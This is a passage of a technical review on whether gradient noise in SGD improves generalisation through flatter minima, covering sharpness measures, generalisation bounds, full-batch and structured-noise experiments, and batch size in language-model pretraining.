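This assumes that the shift is equally large in sharp and flat directions, which needn't be true. Data that determine a weight precisely also make the loss sharp along it. In a correctly specified statistical model with a log-likelihood loss, the variance of the shift is about 1/(Nλ) for N examples and curvature λ. The shift then raises the loss by about 1/(2N) on average in every direction, however sharp.

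Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument from description length is about how precisely the weights must be stored. If a minimum becomes twice as wide in every direction, which takes a quarter of the curvature, each weight needs one bit less, saving a million bits for a million weights.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) describes a related argument for classifiers. Changing the weights moves the boundaries between classes. If the training loss stays low, the boundaries must have been some distance from the training examples, so similar new examples should fall on the correct side too.

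PAC-Bayes bounds turn tolerance to perturbation into a guarantee. They apply to a network with random noise in its weights. Let ε be Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each weight, and let w₀ be a reference point chosen before seeing the data, such as the initial weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{test}}(w+\varepsilon)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[L(w+\varepsilon)] + \sqrt{\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

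Curvature enters through the first term on the right. Near a minimum,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+\varepsilon)] \approx L(w)+\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H$$

More noise raises this term but shrinks the square root. A flat solution tolerates more noise, so the sum of the two terms can be smaller. With 50,000 examples, a distance of 10 from w₀ and the best σ, the bound is the training loss plus about 0.55 when the trace of H is 100, and plus about 0.26 when it is 10. With a trace of 1,000 the bound exceeds 1, so it is useless.

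The bound also depends on the distance from w₀, so flatness alone doesn't determine it. It is only an upper limit on the test loss, so a solution with a lower bound can still have a higher test loss. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that some quantities in such bounds typically correlate with generalisation in the wrong direction.

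### Curvature and differences between runs

Information-theoretic bounds depend on how much the final weights reveal about the training set. If I is the mutual information between the two, the average generalisation gap is at most √(2R²I/N), where R limits how widely the loss varies between examples. I can be infinite for SGD, so researchers bound it for a perturbed copy of the training run and add the change in loss that the perturbation causes.

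*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier bound of this kind on ResNet-18 classifiers. Smaller batches reduced the actual generalisation gap but raised the bound, because the bound includes the variance of the updates during training.

Their own bound lets the perturbation depend on the whole run. The perturbation can then move the final weights toward the average over many runs, mainly along flat directions, where this hardly changes the loss. The remaining differences between runs are in the sharp directions. According to the bound, networks generalise better if the directions in which the final weights vary most have low curvature.

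The bound weights the differences between runs by Hessians of the training and test losses. A simplified version multiplies the curvature in each direction by the variance between runs in that direction, then adds the results. For two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1, the total is 2 if the variances are 0.01 and 1 respectively, and about 100 if the variances are swapped.

This variance is across networks trained independently on different samples of the data, whereas Σ describes weight fluctuations within a single run. Feng and Tu's finding that weights fluctuate less in flatter directions therefore doesn't contradict the favourable alignment in the bound. Two runs can end far apart in directions that the loss hardly constrains, even if each run moves little along them late in training.

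Peng and colleagues trained six networks on CIFAR-10 at each setting. The bound followed the measured generalisation gap as batch size and learning rate changed, and was only a few per cent too high. But most of the bound came from a term that depends on the gradient of the test loss, which they had to estimate from held-out data. The term that measures information was almost zero. The close agreement is therefore weak evidence that alignment between curvature and variance explains the gap.

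### Sharpness without a change in the function

If the labels equal the inputs, the earlier network with one weight in each layer, f = w₂·w₁·x, fits the data exactly whenever w₁w₂ = 1. At these solutions, the Hessian again has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal, so its trace is w₁² + w₂². This is also the largest eigenvalue, because the other eigenvalue is zero. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the trace is 2. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves every output the same, on both training data and new data, but raises the trace to 100.01.

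In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum sharper without changing the network's output. ReLU units pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the output the same. This divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has an equivalent one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large.

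Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region doesn't solve the problem. In the two-weight network, this region extends forever along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 and has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues show that the same happens in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so by this measure all minima are equally flat.

The rescaling argument shows that a solution can generalise well without a small Hessian trace or largest eigenvalue. Flatness may still help predict how well the solutions found by training generalise, since training doesn't rescale layers arbitrarily.

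Researchers responded with measures that ignore rescaling. Adaptive sharpness, from Kwon and colleagues, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. For small random perturbations of relative size ρ, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the average rise in loss is

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2\,H_{ii}$$

Relative flatness, from Petzka and colleagues, combines the curvature of one layer with the size of its weights. Despite the name, low values mean a flat solution. Its theory predicts good generalisation only if the training examples represent the whole data distribution well in the network's features and labels don't change under small changes in those features. Both measures stay constant in the example:

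| Weights | Trace of H | Sum in adaptive sharpness | Relative flatness of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 | 100.01 | 2 | 1 |

### What the flattest solutions have in common

Rescaling can make a solution arbitrarily sharp, but there is a limit to how flat it can make it. In the two-weight network, w₁² + w₂² is at least 2 when the product of the weights is 1, and at least 10 when the product is 5. The lowest trace that rescaling can reach is therefore a property of the function, and it could be related to generalisation.

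Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, proved such a relation for networks with one hidden layer. The labels follow a multi-index model, meaning they depend only on the input's components along a few directions. A network can generalise by finding these directions, but with enough hidden units it can also fit the training data without finding them.

The first case is a solution whose hidden units point nearly at right angles to the true directions, which predicts badly. For ReLU units and N examples, the trace of such a solution is at least √N times the theoretical minimum, up to constant and logarithmic factors, even after the best rescaling. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100.

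They also proved that, in a narrower class of models, all solutions with nearly the minimum trace generalise, with a test loss that approaches the best possible value as N grows. The theorem assumes that a network of the same kind can reproduce the labels almost exactly, and that the standard deviation of the label noise shrinks faster than 1/N, which leaves very little noise in a large dataset.

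In numerical tests with 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, the flattest solution generalised in most of the cases the theory covers. The exception was a ReLU network whose labels depended on a single direction.

The proofs assume Gaussian inputs. Vardhan and colleagues discuss earlier counterexamples by Wen and colleagues and by Schliserman and colleagues, in which inputs take only two values and some of the flattest solutions predict badly. The new theorems also don't rank solutions whose trace is well above the minimum, so they support the noise hypothesis only if training gets close to the flattest solution, which SGD doesn't always do.

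### Comparing thousands of networks

Much of the evidence is correlational. Researchers train many networks with different settings and compare each network's sharpness with its test performance. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and compared over 40 generalisation measures.

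Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) report in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* that PAC-Bayes measures and some sharpness measures correlated well with generalisation. Many measures based on weight size were less reliable.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticises averaging in such studies, because a measure can do well on average and still fail whenever one particular setting changes. It therefore examines changes to one setting at a time. Most measures predicted the effect of a larger training set, but none reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth. When the learning rate changed, measures based on the size of the weights did better than the others. This matters for the noise hypothesis because the learning rate is one of the two settings that control the amount of noise.

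Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger, newer models. They compared only networks with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples. This is an easier test than those in earlier studies, which also compared different architectures.

One set contained 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Across these networks, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, so sharper networks tended to do as well as flatter ones or better. Across all the experiments, which included fine-tuned image and language models, sharpness correlated with training settings such as the learning rate. A higher learning rate went with better generalisation on some tasks but not others.

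The newer benchmark by Nakai and colleagues is more favourable to sharpness. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean and artificially degraded images. Sharpness measures were promising on clean images and among the best for choosing a network with a small generalisation gap on degraded ones, but their usefulness varied with the architecture and the kind of degradation. A network with a small gap can still have low accuracy, because it may do poorly on its training data too.

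These correlations cannot show that flatness causes better generalisation, because a change in learning rate or augmentation can affect sharpness and test accuracy separately.

### Sharper networks that predict better

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) controlled for chance differences between runs by training networks from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, and changing only the regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting). One of these methods was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights.

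The table gives averages over ten runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The Fisher–Rao norm is another measure designed to be unaffected by rescaling. Higher values in the last two columns mean sharper solutions.

| Training | Test accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.9 |
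| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.6 |

The most accurate networks were also the sharpest by a wide margin, so neither measure can be used to rank networks trained in such different ways. The result is weaker evidence about flatness itself, because the networks also differed in how confidently they fitted the training data.

With cross-entropy, the curvature in the last layer depends on the predicted probabilities and approaches zero as they approach 0 or 1. The unregularised networks reached 100% training accuracy with an average loss of about 0.0001, so they had very little curvature. The figures for the two augmented groups imply training accuracies of about 99% and 98%. Less confident predictions could therefore explain much of the augmented networks' sharpness.

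Another experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained networks on entirely random labels and measured sharpness on the correctly labelled images. The networks had learned nothing useful, yet their relative flatness was only 47, about a hundredth of the value for the best networks in the table. Last-layer curvature is low when a network is confident, even if it is wrong. The Fisher–Rao norm did flag the networks trained on random labels, with a value of 283.

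In a simpler test, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points and moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all training and test points correctly, but sharpness increased as the gap narrowed. Closer circles required a more precisely placed boundary, so sharpness reflected the difficulty of the task rather than a failure to generalise.

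Changing the strength of SAM also showed no simple relationship between flatness and accuracy. At the smallest radius, the networks were flatter than without SAM and slightly more accurate, at 73.3%. At a radius of 0.25, they were far sharper and reached 83.5% accuracy. At 0.5, they were still very sharp, but accuracy fell to 62.9%.

### Sharpness and the amount of data

More training data almost always improves generalisation, but Fan and colleagues found that it leads to sharper solutions. They measured sharpness by the volume of the region around a solution in which the training loss stays below a threshold, usually 0.1. To estimate this volume, they moved the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer, and recorded how far they could move them before the loss reached the threshold.

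Researchers trained networks on different fractions of a dataset, then compared them on the loss surface of a small subset. On the surface for 60 MNIST digits, networks trained on only those digits lay in minima with much larger volumes than networks trained on all 60,000. But the networks trained on 60 digits classified only about 67.5% of test digits correctly, compared with 97.7% for those trained on the full dataset. Solutions that generalise better therefore exist on the small dataset's loss surface too, but they are sharp there, and training on the small dataset doesn't find them.

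Most sharp solutions still generalise poorly. When Fan and colleagues added mislabelled examples to the training set, the resulting networks had smaller volumes on the original data and generalised poorly. With the training data held fixed, smaller batches led to larger volumes and better test accuracy, as in Keskar and colleagues' experiments. Flatness therefore helped compare solutions to the same training problem, but it couldn't explain the much larger benefit of more data.

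Grokking was an exception even with fixed data. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only much later. Fan and colleagues trained a small network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, test accuracy rose greatly while the volume shrank steadily, so the network generalised better as it became sharper.

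*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for relative flatness. In a small transformer learning a similar task, the measure stayed high while the network memorised its training data, then dropped sharply around the time it began to generalise. The two studies used different networks, and this one measured curvature in a single layer while the other measured the volume around all the weights. A network can become flatter by one measure and sharper by the other.

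### Changing flatness itself

Testing whether flatness causes better generalisation requires changing flatness and measuring the effect. Han and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards sharpness, as measured by relative flatness. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed at about 60%, compared with 78% at best. For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, it was 38% instead of 43%.

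In other runs they removed the term partway through training. Accuracy then recovered, and on CIFAR-10 the sharpness measure fell from about 2,210 to 1.9. For comparison, they used a similar term to prevent neural collapse, the tight clustering of a network's internal features by class. This did not reduce accuracy, so adding an extra term does not by itself explain the harm.

The experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but the term changes more than flatness. Rewarding last-layer curvature also rewards uncertain predictions, so the term conflicts with cross-entropy, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. They also applied standard regularisation after removing the term, which may have contributed to the recovery.

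Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, identified another problem. To save computation, Han and colleagues used an upper bound on relative flatness instead of the exact value. For one example it is

$$\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,\bigl(1-\|p\|^2\bigr)$$

where W contains the last layer's weights, h the features that enter this layer and p the predicted probabilities. Adding the same vector to the weights for every class raises all the outputs equally, and softmax ignores such a shift. The predictions and the exact relative flatness stay the same, but ‖W‖² can grow without limit. Training can therefore increase the bound without making the solution any sharper.

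Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions and shifted one network in each pair to make its bound 100 times as large. After one training step with the sharpness term, the predictions differed in every pair. These shifts were deliberately extreme. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the bound was at first only 10% to 12% higher than it would have been without any shift.

Longer runs confirmed that the term harms generalisation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 10.6 percentage points lower on average with the term, and rose by 11.9 points after the term was removed and the optimiser settings were changed as planned. But the runs did not consistently show grokking, in which a model first memorises the training data and later generalises. Opazo concludes that the runs leave open whether exact relative flatness is necessary for generalisation.

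If the noise hypothesis is right, making an ordinary solution flatter should also improve it. Han and colleagues note that encouraging flatter minima brings no substantial improvement, although making solutions sharper does harm. SAM often raises accuracy, but it isn't clear that flatness is the reason. With SAM, Fan and colleagues found larger volumes and modest gains in accuracy, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found a gain of seven percentage points in networks that were sharper by both measures in the table.

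## What happens to test accuracy when the noise is removed, reshaped or replaced?

Image classifiers trained without any gradient noise can match the accuracy of SGD, but the clearest demonstration used an added penalty that imitates the noise's predicted effect. When training does rely on noise, its shape matters. In a small network, noise concentrated in the sharpest directions improved test accuracy, while isotropic noise of the same total strength did not. Small batches, which make gradients noisier, help networks that train on the same examples many times but not networks that see each example once.

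### Full-batch training

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images at every step and compared it with a well-tuned SGD run. With SGD's settings, full-batch training was about 20 percentage points less accurate. They then closed this gap in stages. Each full-batch row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

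| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the original gap had more to do with optimisation than with generalisation. In 300 passes through the data, SGD made 117,000 updates and full-batch training made 300, which was too few to fit even the training images well. Longer training and clipping recovered 18.4 of the 20.3 points. Clipping limits the length of the gradient, which keeps steps short when training becomes unstable. Full-batch training then had a similar training loss to SGD, but its error on new images was still about 6%, compared with 4%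 for SGD, and the noise hypothesis is meant to explain this remaining difference.

Adding a gradient penalty to full-batch training closed the gap in test accuracy with SGD. Geiping and colleagues took the penalty from the modified loss that SGD approximately follows, and computed it on fixed blocks of 128 or 32 images instead of random minibatches. The penalty rises with the trace of the noise covariance C, so it steered the full-batch run away from weights where minibatches would have produced a lot of noise, even though the run itself had no gradient noise.

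The experiment shows that high accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't require random minibatches. It may still require the effect that theory predicts for them, because Geiping and colleagues added that effect back explicitly. Where noise follows curvature, penalising the trace of C also penalises curvature, so the result is compatible with a version of the hypothesis in which random sampling is just one way to produce a preference for flat solutions.

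The penalty doesn't imitate SGD exactly, though. At the original learning rate, it raised accuracy only from 93.85% to 94.70%. Most of the remaining gain came when Geiping and colleagues doubled the peak learning rate to 0.8, which slightly lowered accuracy without the penalty. But the learning rate η also multiplies the penalty, so doubling it also doubled the penalty. At its peak, the penalty's coefficient was eight times what the formula gives for the SGD run, whose learning rate peaked at 0.1. A penalty of this form is therefore enough to reach SGD's accuracy, but the weaker one implicit in SGD may not account for the whole difference.

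Adding the penalty to SGD did not significantly change test accuracy (95.81%). This could be because SGD already has the same bias, or because both methods are close to the best accuracy this network can reach. Sharpness-aware minimisation did not significantly improve accuracy in full-batch training. This is weak evidence against flatness being the whole explanation, although plots of the loss along a random direction looked flatter after clipping and the penalty.

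These runs were still partly random because the training images were randomly flipped and cropped. Geiping and colleagues removed this randomness by making ten altered copies of the dataset in advance and keeping them fixed. Fully deterministic training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. Without any altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17% and retuned SGD 90.07%. The method also gave slightly higher accuracy than SGD with the same settings on three larger networks, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121.

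### Noise of the same strength but a different shape

Full-batch training alone can't show which properties of the noise matter, so researchers add artificial noise to the full gradient and compare the result with SGD. Geiping and colleagues tried this with their unmodified full-batch run. Accuracy was 75.4% without added noise, 61.4% with simple additive noise and 79.3% with noise proportional to the gradient. They report only one strength of each kind of noise, and only 300 updates, so these results are weak evidence of what well-tuned noise could do.

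Zhu and colleagues made a more careful comparison with a small convolutional network of 11,330 weights. They trained it on 1,000 correctly labelled Fashion-MNIST images and another 200 with random labels. They first ran full-batch gradient descent for 3,000 steps, until the network fit every training label. They then continued from that solution with several kinds of noise, or none, all at a learning rate of 0.07. In the noisy runs, the total variance of the noise matched that of SGD with a batch size of 20.

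| Noise | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.22% |
| Isotropic | 66.17% |
| Diagonal entries of C only | 66.41% |
| C, restricted to its 20 strongest directions | 68.83% |
| H, restricted to its 20 sharpest directions | 68.74% |
| The single sharpest direction of H | 68.90% |
| Minibatch noise (SGD) | 68.79% |

The results fall into two groups, about 2.5 points apart in test accuracy. Noise aligned with the sharp directions did as well as SGD and led to flatter solutions, measured by the average rise in loss under small random changes to the weights. Isotropic noise left the network at about its starting accuracy, even when Zhu and colleagues tuned the noise strength separately. The diagonal version gives each weight the right amount of noise but removes the correlations between weights, which also removes most of the alignment with the sharp directions.

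This is the most direct evidence that curvature-dependent noise improves test accuracy, because the H-shaped noise takes its direction from the curvature alone. It also shows that noise needn't be proportional to curvature across the whole network, since a single direction was enough. Matching the noise to the curvature in the flat directions, where measurements of C and H are least certain, made no visible difference.

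However, the experiment started from an unusually bad solution, because it fit all the training labels, a sixth of which were random. Any noise that disturbs this fit could improve test accuracy. The aligned noise changed both flatness and accuracy, so the experiment can't show that flatness caused the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues also trained VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 and on 25,000 images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. SGD's test accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than that of matched isotropic noise on one dataset and 6.0 points higher on the other. Calculating C or H would have taken too much computation for these networks, so they tested only isotropic and diagonal noise. The larger experiments therefore confirm that isotropic noise is a poor substitute for SGD's noise, but they don't show that alignment with curvature makes the difference.

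### Noise with the same covariance

A network such as ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its noise covariance C has over 100 trillion entries. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, found a way to add noise with this covariance without ever computing the matrix. They multiply the gradient of each training example by a random weight:

$$\tilde g=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac1N+v_i\right)\nabla\ell_i(w)$$

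The random numbers vᵢ average to zero. In ordinary SGD, the bracket is 1/B for the examples in the minibatch and 0 for the rest. If the vᵢ are Gaussian with the same covariance as in SGD, the gradient noise is also Gaussian and its covariance is exactly C. This noise changes with the weights just as minibatch noise does.

They compared this Gaussian noise with three other kinds. The first dropped a small correction to the covariance. The second included each example independently with a fixed probability, so the batch size varied. The third applied Gaussian random weights to only a small sample of the examples. They tested a small convolutional network on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, a VGG-11 on 25,000 SVHN images, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation or weight decay. All four kinds of noise led to about the same test accuracy as SGD.

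It therefore matters little whether the noise is Gaussian or has the distribution that minibatches produce. Wu, Hu and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear regression, where their error bound depends only on the covariance of the random weights, not on other features of their distribution. In another experiment, they trained ResNet-18 with the usual data augmentation. Large-batch training did worse than small-batch SGD, but matched it when they added noise and tuned the noise's strength.

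Their Gaussian experiment is the kind needed to settle the dispute over why SGD reaches lower sharpness than full-batch training, but they measured test accuracy rather than the largest eigenvalue of H, so the dispute remains open. For generalisation, at least, noise with the right covariance seems to be enough.

All these kinds of noise have nearly the same C, which determines the strength of the noise, how it fades as the loss falls, and which directions it acts in. The experiments therefore can't show which of these features is responsible. Comparing C-shaped and H-shaped noise in a large network, with equal total variance throughout training, would be more informative.

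### Isotropic noise in delayed generalisation

Isotropic noise also appears to fail in Acharya and Dhakal's *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026). They trained small networks on modular addition, a task where grokking often occurs. With AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately, the networks eventually passed 99% test accuracy on all but the smallest versions of the task. SGD with added isotropic noise did not reach this level in a million steps at any of the wide range of noise strengths they tried. They conclude that generalisation in this task needs anisotropic noise.

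The controls don't support that conclusion. The AdamW run used the full training set at every step, so it had no minibatch noise. Acharya and Dhakal's "gradient variance" is a running average of squared gradients, which AdamW uses to rescale the step for each weight. The other runs differed in both the optimiser and the noise, and Acharya and Dhakal note that plain SGD often fails to generalise on such tasks even with weight decay. Isolating the effect of the noise's shape would require separate runs with isotropic and anisotropic noise of equal strength, using the same optimiser.

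At one strength, isotropic noise raised test accuracy on some tasks to between 60% and 80%, above the run without noise. The experiment also fits badly with the usual view that flatter solutions generalise better, because the solution that generalised was much sharper than the one that only memorised the training data.

### Stronger and weaker noise

Changing the batch size or learning rate changes the strength of the noise, but it also changes the number of updates or the length of each step. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, avoided this by combining the gradients of two independent minibatches, g₁ and g₂:

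$$\tilde g = a\,g_1+(1-a)\,g_2$$

The two coefficients add up to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. The noise covariance is multiplied by a² + (1 − a)², which doesn't change the shape of C. For example, with a = 2 the update uses 2g₁ − g₂, and the noise variance is five times as large.

Three networks were trained with Adam, without augmentation or weight decay. Each run stopped when the training loss fell below 0.001, so all the networks fitted their training data about equally well. The table compares the best accuracy from ordinary small-batch training with the best from a batch size of 5,000 with stronger noise, averaged over ten runs.

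| Network and data | Best ordinary training | Batch size 5,000, stronger noise | Increase in noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 90.17% (B = 900) | 90.35% | 13 times |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 88.05% (B = 100) | 88.26% | 181 times |
| Larger convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.40% (B = 600) | 61.53% | 41 times |

Large batches thus lose their disadvantage when the noise is strong enough, which supports the view that noise strength contributes to the small-batch advantage. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate strength in each case. Mori and Ueda report that large batches with extra noise did slightly better than small ones, and suggest this is because the large-batch noise is closer to Gaussian. The differences are only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, about the size of the variation between runs, so I wouldn't rely on them much.

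Using Adam also makes the results harder to interpret, because Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Stronger noise makes those gradients larger and so shortens the steps, especially for the weights with the noisiest gradients. Plain SGD would have been a cleaner test because it doesn't rescale steps this way.

More noise doesn't help every network. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, varied the ratio η/B together with a scale factor on the network's output. When this factor is large, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data and the network behaves almost like a linear model, which is called lazy training. When the factor is small, the weights must change more, and the network learns its own features.

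They trained fully connected networks to separate even from odd MNIST digits, and convolutional networks to separate animals from other objects in CIFAR-10. The loss they chose becomes exactly zero once the network classifies every example with a sufficient margin, so training ends by itself and no run is cut short. With 1,024 training examples, the results depended on the regime:

- In feature learning, both kinds of network did best at a noise strength fairly close to the highest at which training was stable.
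- In lazy training on MNIST, more noise first made the fully connected network slightly worse and then better, just before training became unstable.
- In lazy training on CIFAR-10, more noise made the convolutional network worse. With larger training sets, accuracy fell at first but then began to improve.

In lazy training, the noise strength at which test error began to improve fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data roughly halved the noise needed. Sclocchi and colleagues explain this by how far the weights move. The relative change in the weights grew roughly in proportion to η/B and also increased with the amount of data, and test error began to improve when the weights had changed by about as much as their initial size.

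They argue that noise increases the weights in directions irrelevant to the task. The useful weights must then grow larger before the network can fit every example, which prolongs training and moves the network out of the lazy regime. They offer this as an alternative to the idea that noise finds broader minima. Their measurements support the longer training and larger weight changes but don't rule out a contribution from flatness. In the main experiments, they varied η/B by changing the learning rate, so noise and step size changed together.

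These findings help explain why studies differ on whether noise is useful. Two experiments with the same noise can have opposite results if one network is learning features and the other is nearly linear, or if one is trained on much more data.

### When every example is new

All these experiments reuse the training examples. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared this with single-pass training, in which the network sees each example only once. They used three combinations of model and data:

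| Model | Single-pass data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images | 50,000 of these images |
| ConvNext-T, a convolutional network | ImageNet, 10 augmented passes as an approximation | A tenth of ImageNet |
| GPT-2-small, 124 million weights | C4, a collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 |

When the data repeated, large batches did better at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower test loss. In single-pass training, larger batches did better at any given number of steps, and there was no sign that small batches led to better solutions.

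There is reason to expect a difference when every example is new, because the minibatch gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on the whole data distribution. The network has no fixed training set to overfit, so there is no generalisation gap for noise to reduce. The result was still not certain in advance, because noise could have influenced which solution training finds, and weight decay improved results even in the single-pass setting.

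Vyas and colleagues tested whether small-batch runs, which have noisier gradients, learn something different from large-batch runs. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps, then switched to batches of 512. The loss dropped quickly, then followed the same curve as a run that had used large batches from the start, shifted in time. They also compared the probabilities that the networks assigned to each possible answer. Soon after the switch, these were as close to those of a large-batch run as two independent large-batch runs' probabilities were to each other at the same loss.

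They conclude that noisy training follows roughly the same path as noiseless training, with some random deviation. This conclusion applies to the networks' outputs, not their weights. Noise may still have moved the weights to a flatter or sharper part of a valley, since a network's curvature can change while its outputs stay the same. Any such movement made little difference to the predictions.

Comparing runs after the same number of steps also favours large batches, because a batch of 512 contains eight times as much data as a batch of 64. This comparison is sensible for isolating the effect of noise, but it doesn't show that large batches are better for a fixed amount of data, where small batches benefit from more updates.

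### Language-model pretraining

Developers have usually pretrained language models with a single pass over most of their data. In that setting, the results of Vyas and colleagues leave the noise hypothesis little to explain. A small batch may still help optimisation by allowing more updates per token.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) fits this view. It compared a constant small batch, a constant large batch, and one that started small and grew during training. The constant large batch ended with the highest loss. The growing batch ended with a loss 0.0053 lower than the constant small batch, using 43% fewer updates, and the growing and constant small batches performed similarly on downstream tasks and on other text. If strong noise late in training led to solutions that transfer better, the growing batch, which had less noise by then, should have done worse on those tasks and texts.

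Curvature can still matter for the choice of batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) increased the batch size 16-fold partway through pretraining, which made the loss higher than with small batches. Keeping small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of this difference over the next 8% of training. Keeping them in the same number of random directions barely helped.

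This finding is about loss during pretraining, so it doesn't show that noise improves generalisation. It may not show that noise in sharp directions is useful either, because small-batch training also makes more updates for the same amount of data. The paper's theory concerns how quickly training makes progress in directions with different ratios of curvature to noise.

Repeating data brings the small-batch advantage back. High-quality text is limited, and in Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, models with up to 1.5 billion weights trained many times on the same billion tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately. Batches of 64 sequences gave the lowest validation loss for all three model sizes:

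| Model size | Best loss, batch of 64 | Best loss, batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.332 | 3.416 |
| 474 million | 3.093 | 3.136 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.977 | 3.124 |

For the largest model, the difference means that small-batch training gave the correct next token a probability about 16% higher, as a geometric average. Repeating the experiment with different samples of text changed the loss by only a few thousandths. Public training recipes for models of similar size use batches of 512 to 2,048 sequences.

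A lack of updates can't explain the result for the 1.5-billion-weight model. Late in training, the large-batch run had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss than the run with batches of 64, so it was overfitting more. But the run with batches of 16 also overfitted more than the run with batches of 64, despite its stronger gradient noise. Min attributes this to the extra updates, which kept lowering the training loss after they had stopped helping on new text. Intermediate batch sizes also mostly did best on eight downstream benchmarks, though those results were noisier.

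Other ways of limiting overfitting reduced the advantage of small batches. Min cut the text into new sequences on every pass, used the same weights for the model's input and output tokens, and applied weight decay to those shared weights. For the largest model, these changes narrowed the difference between batches of 64 and 512 from 0.147 to 0.084. In the two smaller models, the best batch size rose from 64 to 128. As in full-batch training on CIFAR-10, explicit regularisation could provide part of the benefit of small batches.

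Validation loss and downstream performance did not always improve together. Min also tried DiLoCo, which trains several copies of a model separately on smaller batches and periodically combines their changes. Compared with ordinary training for the same number of steps, DiLoCo raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, by about 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points, but it did not consistently lower validation loss. The loss alone may therefore not reflect some effects of how a model trains, though DiLoCo changes much more than the noise.

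None of this shows that the noise must follow curvature. Min varied the batch size, which changes the strength of the noise but doesn't isolate the effect of its shape. Adding structured gradient noise to large-batch training could have tested that effect, but an attempt to do so failed because the gradients repeatedly spiked and training became unstable.

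## Can noise help without making the solution flatter?

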